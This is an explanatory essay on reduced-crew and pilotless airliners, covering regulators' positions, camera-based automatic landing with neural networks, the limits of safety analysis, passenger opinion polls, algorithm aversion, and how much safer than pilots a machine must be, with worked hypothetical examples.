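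No large airliner has approval to fly passengers this way. FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit* reports that a decision on the rules is unlikely before the end of the decade. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) includes a new task to bring the warning systems of existing large aircraft closer to current standards, which would help two-pilot crews.

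The FAA became stricter about small jets in September 2026, when it stopped issuing exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citations designed for two. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that, over 18 years, these aircraft flown by one pilot had accidents about twice as often as similar Citations, also flown by one pilot, that were certified under the rules for lighter aircraft. The comparison therefore does not show the benefit of a second pilot. It may show the benefit of a cockpit designed for one, which would support the manufacturers' argument. But the FAA found poor training and falsified records among those using the exemptions, which could explain part of the difference.

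### Finding the runway with a camera

An ordinary automatic landing needs radio beams precise enough to guide the aircraft to touchdown, and most of the world's runways lack them. A camera-based system can work without equipment on the ground. A neural network, trained on many labelled images, marks the corners or edges of the runway in each picture. Given the runway's real length and width, the software can then calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's shape in the picture.

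A camera could also check the radio beams. At Munich the aircraft was already below the cloud when the localizer signal bent, so a camera could have shown that it was still on the centre line. A camera would not have helped at Sydney, where the aircraft was in cloud.

Fog affects cameras in much the same way as eyes. The contrast of a distant object falls exponentially with distance:

*C* = *C*₀e^(−3*d*/*V*)

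Here *C*₀ is the contrast close up, *d* is the distance and *V* is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A camera that could work with a tenth of that contrast would see only about 1.8 times as far. When visibility is 300 metres, it would see about 530 metres, but an aircraft at 200 feet is still some 1,100 metres from the touchdown zone. Bright runway lights are visible from further away than painted markings, but their light also fades exponentially with distance. Radar with wavelengths of a few millimetres gets through fog much better but shows less detail, the same trade-off that Taylor described in 1945. Camera landing is therefore mainly useful for bringing automatic landing to more runways in reasonable weather, not for replacing the ILS in fog.

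Airbus tested the idea on an A350 in a project called Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing, which ended in 2020. Airbus says it made more than 500 flights, about 450 of them to collect video for training and refining the software. Six more flights tested the automatic functions, each with five take-offs and landings. Thirty landings are enough to show that the method works on a large airliner, but even if all of them succeeded, they would rule out only a failure rate above about one in ten.

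### Why the usual safety analysis does not fit

The usual analysis combines the failure rates of separate parts. For software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement. A neural network contains millions of numbers set by training, and none of them corresponds to a requirement. It can also give a wrong answer when no part has failed, because an image differs from those it was trained on. Extra channels running the same network would repeat its errors, as they would any design error.

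Test scores can also be misleading because they don't show how errors are distributed. Suppose a network scores 99.9%, getting one image in 1,000 wrong, and the camera takes 20 images a second during the last minute of the approach. If the errors are scattered, each landing has about one error in 1,200 images, which the software can ignore. But the score would be the same if all the errors came from one landing in 1,000, perhaps at dusk on a wet runway, and the network would then be wrong for that entire approach.

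One remedy is to define an operating domain: the runways, weather, light and approach angles in which the system may work. Engineers then have to show that their training and test images cover it. The number of combinations grows quickly with each added factor, and ten factors with five levels each give nearly ten million. Computer-generated images can fill the gaps if the network responds to them as it does to real ones.

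Another remedy is a monitor that rejects bad answers during flight. If a network marks several points on the runway, for example, the monitor can check whether any single aircraft position would explain all of them. If none does, at least one point is wrong. This catches scattered errors well, but it can miss a consistent one, such as mistaking a parallel taxiway for the runway.

It is also hard to prove that a monitor is reliable enough. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error on one approach in 10,000 and the target is one in ten million. The monitor can then miss at most one error in 1,000. Showing this directly would take about 3,000 errors, all of them caught, which would require about 30 million approaches. Engineers would need the same number of approaches to test the whole system without analysing its parts. They can create errors deliberately in a simulator, but only the kinds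 they think of.

Regulators are therefore writing rules for how companies develop and supervise such systems. EASA published its first proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works with them in a team, so it does not yet address a landing that nobody supervises. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the European Union's AI Act and expects it to maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* says the requirements are not tied to any particular technology and cover transparency, human oversight and safety throughout a system's life.

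These general specifications are due to become final in 2027, and rules for some areas of aviation are due in 2028, according to EASA's 2026 safety plan. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for each area. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have worked on a joint standard (ARP6983/ED-324) for developing products that contain machine learning. Like existing software standards, it covers the development process and does not yield a failure probability.

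### Cargo aircraft with nobody on board

Small cargo aircraft are likely candidates for flying without a pilot on board, because a crash would endanger only people on the ground or in other aircraft. Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is seeking FAA certification for a system that flies a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined turboprop, from taxi to landing while a remote pilot supervises. The FAA accepted the company's certification plan in 2023, and that November a Caravan flew for about 12 minutes with nobody on board.

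When the FAA accepts a plan, it agrees on what the company has to show, but the company still has to show it. Reliable Robotics said its plan needed no special conditions or exemptions from existing rules. A landing system that depended on a neural network could hardly have avoided them, because the existing rules are written for software that engineers can trace to requirements.

The remote pilot can talk to controllers and choose another airport, as a pilot on board can, but only while the radio link works. If the link fails, the aircraft has to finish the flight by itself, so its designers cannot count on the remote pilot to handle a failure that also cuts the link.

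## What passengers accept, and how much safer a machine must be

In most polls, a majority say they would be unwilling to fly on a pilotless aircraft, or uneasy about it, though the size of the majority depends on who asks and how. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the Swiss bank UBS, 54% said they would refuse to board a remote-controlled aircraft (Nusca, 2017). UBS had estimated that pilotless aircraft could save airlines as much as $35 billion a year and cut American fares by about a tenth.

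Pilots' unions have reported stronger opposition. ALPA (2018) commissioned a poll of Americans in which 81% said they would not be comfortable on an aircraft without pilots. ALPA (2024) reported that a transport workers' federation got a figure of 76% in a global survey. *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*, a release from the Australian pilots' union AIPA, reports that 89% of the 1,022 people the union polled in November 2023 would feel less safe with only one pilot.

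It is easy to answer "no" to these questions. A passenger who feels less safe with one pilot than with two may still fly. The 2018 poll also contained a leading question. Ipsos' *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners* (2018) reports that pollsters told 1,109 adults about a bill that would spend taxpayers' money on removing a pilot from cargo aircraft, as a first step to removing all pilots from all airlines. Surprisingly, 21% supported it.

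A more neutral question split people more evenly. Matt Vance, a researcher at St. Louis University, asked 1,506 people how likely they were to agree to fly on a future airliner with no crew in the cockpit. *Research*, from the aviation news site AVweb, reports that 44% put the chance above 50%. AVweb readers made up almost a quarter of the sample and were less willing than the rest.

Stephen Rice, Scott Winter and their colleagues have run experiments on passengers' attitudes to pilotless flight for over a decade. Rice, Kraemer and colleagues (2014), in *Passengers from India and the United States Have Differential Opinions*, found that attitudes to autonomous autopilots differed between the two countries. Ragbir, Baugh and colleagues (2018), in *How Nationality, Weather, Wind, and Distance Affect Consumer Willingness to Fly*, gave 161 American and 137 Indian volunteers scenarios with different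 flight conditions. Small volunteer samples like these are better for comparing scenarios than for estimating how many people would fly. People generally much prefer a human in the cockpit, but a significant minority would board without one (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2019, *What factors predict the type of person who is willing to fly*), and an airline could start with these passengers.

The newest large polls are about cars. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February, and 71% said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. When YouGov asked 1,002 Americans to choose between a driverless taxi and one with a human driver, at the same price and convenience, 78% chose the human driver. In Britain, 85% did, according to YouGov (2025). Of the Americans YouGov polled, 29% would be comfortable in a driverless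 taxi only in good weather. If air passengers felt the same, they would trust automatic landing least in fog, where it has the clearest advantage over a pilot.

EASA has been preparing a public survey on artificial intelligence in aviation for 2026. Its five scenarios, listed in Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?*, include drones that land themselves and airliners that taxi themselves, but not an airliner without pilots. The results will not determine what EASA certifies.

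### Landings that passengers do not notice

Passengers' behaviour is harder to interpret than their stated opinions. If airlines make 350,000 automatic landings a year with 130 passengers on each aircraft, about 45 million passengers land this way annually, mostly without knowing it. They have accepted the airline's judgement, but they haven't chosen a machine over a pilot. Two pilots also supervise each landing, so a passenger who knew it was automatic and approved might still refuse to fly without them.

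Long use does not necessarily make people comfortable with automation. The law firm Kennedys found that only 31% of British respondents were comfortable with autonomous trains, although London has had automatically driven trains since the 1960s. Some respondents may not have known this. A pollster could find out how much such ignorance matters by telling half the respondents about automatic landing before asking everyone about pilotless aircraft. The information might reassure people, or it might alarm them because nobody had told them before.

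Trust in pilots probably matters as much as distrust of machines. AP-NORC's *Most continue to view air travel as a safe mode of transportation* (2025) reports that Americans had the most confidence in pilots to keep flying safe, and the least in federal agencies, among the groups in the poll. Only 55% had at least moderate confidence in the agencies, which would have to certify a pilotless airliner.

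### Abandoning the better forecaster

Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for people's preference for a human judge over a statistical rule that does better. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether one cause is that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. Their five experiments had 2,367 participants in all.

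In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They had to predict how well real students had done relative to their classmates, on a scale of 0 to 100, from the students' applications. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. The experiment went as follows:

1. One group made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. A second group saw the model's results, a third saw both, and a fourth skipped the practice.
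2. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each prediction within five points.

The model was the better choice for every group, with an average error of 22 points against 27 for the participants. But people who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

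The researchers got the same result when people predicted how many airline passengers departed from each American state, a task on which human errors were about twice as large as the model's. Seeing the model perform lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, but their confidence in the human fell significantly in only one after they saw the human perform.

The "algorithm aversion" in these experiments was a low tolerance for errors people saw a machine make, not a general dislike of machines. People who had not seen the model's results were more confident in the model than in the human. People were also more willing to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger than when it was themselves, though this compares separate experiments. An air passenger chooses between a machine and a stranger, so aversion may be weaker in an airliner than in a car the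 passenger could drive.

Aversion to algorithms also weakens when people keep some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output even slightly. Military pilots can override or switch off their collision avoidance system, which may be part of why they came to trust it, but passengers have no such control over an autopilot.

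Public alarm after one accident caused by automation isn't necessarily a bias. If landing software makes a mistake, every aircraft with that software may do the same in the same conditions, whereas one pilot's mistake is weak evidence about other pilots. After the second 737 MAX crash, passengers had good reason to avoid the whole type. The participants in the experiments don't have this excuse, because they had seen the model's typical errors and their own side by side.

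### Four or five times as safe

Researchers have tried to measure how much safer than a person a machine must be, almost always by studying cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The surveys approached the question indirectly, by having one group rate the risks of human driving and another those of self-driving cars. Each person saw statements such as "for every 10,000 persons per year, 1 person died in road traffic crashes", with death rates from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, and rated how acceptable each was.

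The researchers then fitted a line for each group that relates the share of people who accept a risk to the logarithm of that risk. They used the lines to find the two death rates that the same share of people would accept. The acceptable death rate for self-driving cars was lower by a factor of 4.7 in China and 5.5 in South Korea. For injuries, the factors were 2.4 and 4.0.

Nobody in these surveys said "five times". The factor depends on how steep the lines are, as an invented example shows. Suppose that at any given death rate, 17 percentage points fewer people accept self-driving cars, and that each tenfold cut in risk wins over another 25 points. The required factor is:

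10^(17/25) ≈ 4.8

If a tenfold cut in risk raised acceptance by 40 points instead, closing the same 17-point gap would take only a 2.7-fold cut. People who hardly distinguish one small risk from another will therefore appear to demand a very large safety margin.

Human driving also falls short of the safety that participants said they would accept. Half of the South Koreans accepted a death rate from human drivers of about 1 in 100,000 a year, but the actual rate was more than eight times as high. In China, the actual rate was about 90 times the rate half the participants accepted. People in both countries still use cars, so a regulator shouldn't treat these answers as the limit of what people will tolerate. The comparison between human and automated driving is more useful than either absolute figure.

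Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked Americans how much safer than the average driver a car would have to be, at minimum, before they would ride in it. They explained that a car 10% safer avoids 10% of the accidents that average drivers have. Of the respondents asked about self-driving cars, only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer.

Part of the reason is that most people think they drive well. The median respondent believed that if everyone drove as he or she did, 66% of accidents would disappear. To that person, a car that drove slightly better than average would seem like a worse driver than they are. But in another experiment, half of the 1,925 participants were told about this bias. Those participants lowered their ratings of their own driving from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving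 cars did not change significantly.

In that experiment, people on average wanted even a hired human driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, and a self-driving car to be safer than 79%. Much of the demand for safety therefore comes from being driven by someone else, and the rest from the driver being a machine.

### From cars to airliners

The better-than-average effect should matter much less in the air, because almost no passenger expects to fly better than the captain. That removes one reason to demand extreme safety from the machine. But passengers compare the machine with trained professionals rather than with the average motorist, who may be drunk or looking at a phone.

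Airliners also start from a far safer record than cars. In 2017 Mike Sinnett, a Boeing vice-president, said that carmakers had to beat 40,000 deaths a year, whereas "we have to be as good as zero", The Air Current reported. Suppose airliners with pilots have one fatal accident in ten million flights. A machine five times as safe would have one in 50 million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 150 million flights without a fatal accident, or more than four years of all the world's airline traffic.

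Small aircraft are more like cars in this respect, because they crash more often. The Air Current cites the helicopter that crashed near Los Angeles in January 2020, killing the basketball player Kobe Bryant and eight others, after the pilot flew into cloud and became disoriented. An autonomous helicopter presumably would not have become disoriented. But regulators would not have let it stray into cloud, and the planned routes it would need could also have protected a human pilot.

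### Four thresholds

The lowest standard usually proposed is that the machine be as safe as the average pilot. The argument for this standard is that if the machine has even slightly fewer accidents, using it prevents deaths, and refusing it because it is imperfect means accepting the pilots' accidents instead. But crews differ in skill, so a passenger whose airline trains its pilots unusually well would be less safe with a machine that only matched the average.

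Requiring a machine to match the best pilots would protect that passenger. This standard also fits the idea that a manufacturer can copy the best available performance into every aircraft, which no airline can do with people. But regulators can't identify the best pilots from accident records. At a rate of one fatal accident per ten million flights, a pilot who makes 20,000 flights in a career has a 99.8% chance of never having one. Regulators would have to rank pilots by something else, such as simulator tests or touchdown accuracy, and the pilots who do best on those may not be the best in an emergency.

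A fixed margin, such as ten times safer than the average pilot, allows for errors in the estimate. A machine that appears ten times safer will still be at least as safe as a pilot if engineers have underestimated its accident rate by a factor of up to ten. The British requirement for automatic landing had such a margin over the accident rate from all causes. A margin also partly meets public demands. But choosing ten rather than three or thirty is arbitrary unless the number reflects how wrong such estimates tend to be, and a large margin can keep a safer machine out of service for years.

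In practice, the strictest test of a new autopilot may be whether it is safer alone than with a pilot. An airline that buys a better autopilot can keep its pilots, so it should remove them only if the machine does better without them. This could be the case if pilots seldom catch the machine's faults and sometimes disconnect it when it is working.

### Does waiting cost lives?

The best-known argument for a low threshold comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes their model of road deaths under 500 possible futures. Two of them show the reasoning:

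| | Introduce early | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Almost perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

RAND found that waiting did not reduce deaths in the long run in any of the futures it modeled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

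Most of the benefit comes from the assumption that the cars improve by driving, from 10% safer than people in 2020 to about 90% safer by 2035. If developers could make the same progress through simulation and supervised testing, waiting would do far less harm. Kalra also acknowledged that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and said this had no influence on the work.

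The argument for introducing a machine as soon as it is slightly safer than people is much weaker for airliners than for cars. With 35 million flights a year and one fatal accident in ten million, there would be 3.5 fatal accidents a year. A machine 10% safer than pilots would prevent about one every three years, so delaying it for ten years would allow three or four accidents it could have prevented. But if the estimate were wrong and the machine were twice as dangerous as pilots, introducing it everywhere would cause that many extra accidents in a single year. On the road, a 10% improvement would save about 4,000 American lives a year, so delay would do much more harm.

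Aircraft in a fleet share software, so a single flaw can also cause failures in many of them at around the same time. Even if the average accident rate stayed the same, several aircraft could crash before anyone understood the cause. Once the flaw is found, one correction can protect the whole fleet, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one. The harm from a shared flaw therefore depends on how quickly the manufacturer finds it and whether regulators ground the aircraft in the meantime.

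Another objection concerns responsibility. Koopman and Wu (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, rank the governance of deployment as the leading ethical issue, and ask who decides what is safe enough and on what data. The manufacturer usually has the best data and the most to gain from a favourable answer. When a captain makes a fatal mistake, there is at least a person whose job was to prevent it, whereas no court convicted the companies until 17 years after the Air France 447 crash. This objection supports settling liability and opening the data to outsiders before deployment, but it does not show that the machine is more dangerous.

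People may also reject a safer option because of the kind of risk it carries. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose between two vaccines. The first failed to protect 2% of people, while the second failed to protect only 1% but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Participants were willing to choose the first, although it left them about twice as likely to come to harm. An autopilot that crashes a sound aircraft is like the second vaccine, and the designers of the fighter jets' system ranked avoiding such accidents above preventing other crashes.

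Respecting a preference for human pilots would mean letting passengers choose, which is possible only while some airlines still fly with pilots. People on the ground never get that choice. The need for consent is therefore a reason to introduce pilotless flights gradually, label them clearly, and set a stricter standard for risks that people can't avoid. If the machine is safer, consent can't justify keeping human pilots on every flight indefinitely, because passengers who would prefer the machine haven't consented to the extra risk.

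### Safer on average, worse in rare conditions

The same machine can meet one threshold and fail another. In a hypothetical example, airlines make 100 million flights, 99 million in ordinary conditions and 1 million in unusual ones, such as severe icing or widespread interference with satellite signals.

| Who flies | Accidents in ordinary conditions | Accidents in unusual conditions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
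| Average crews with today's autopilots | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| The best crews with today's autopilots | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| The new machine alone | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Average crews supervising the new machine | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The supervising crews have more accidents than the machine in ordinary conditions because they sometimes disconnect it when it is working properly. In unusual conditions they catch more than half of its failures.

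| Threshold | What the machine must achieve | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with average crews | No more than 20 accidents | Let it fly alone |
| Parity with the best crews | No more than 10 | Let it fly alone |
| Ten times safer than average crews | No more than 2 | Keep the pilots |
| Better than crew and machine together | Fewer than 6 | Keep the pilots, supervising the machine |
| Parity with average crews in all conditions | No more than 16 in ordinary conditions and 4 in unusual ones | Keep the pilots, at least in unusual conditions |

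The last row gives the principle behind EASA's ban on averaging the risk of automatic landing over all landings. Under that principle, a machine that prevents 12 accidents out of 20 would be unacceptable here. Someone who flies all over the world, and is no more likely than anyone else to meet unusual conditions, should prefer the machine to an average crew, but someone who lives where satellite interference is common should not.

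An airline could also let the machine fly alone in ordinary conditions and assign crews with today's autopilots to the unusual ones. If it recognised every unusual flight before departure, there would be 1 + 4 = 5 accidents, fewer than with crews supervising the new machine on every flight. If it recognised only a share *x*, the total would be:

1 + 4*x* + 7(1 − *x*) = 8 − 3*x*

The airline would have to recognise more than two-thirds of the unusual flights in advance to do better than the supervising crews.

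The machine's advantage also depends on the unusual conditions staying rare. If they rose from 1% of flights to about 1.4%, the machine would no longer be safer than the best crews. At about 5%, it would no longer be safer than average crews either.

A trial of a million flights would probably not reveal the problem. The machine would meet unusual conditions about 10,000 times and have 0.08 accidents on average, so the trial would have a 92% chance of ending without one.
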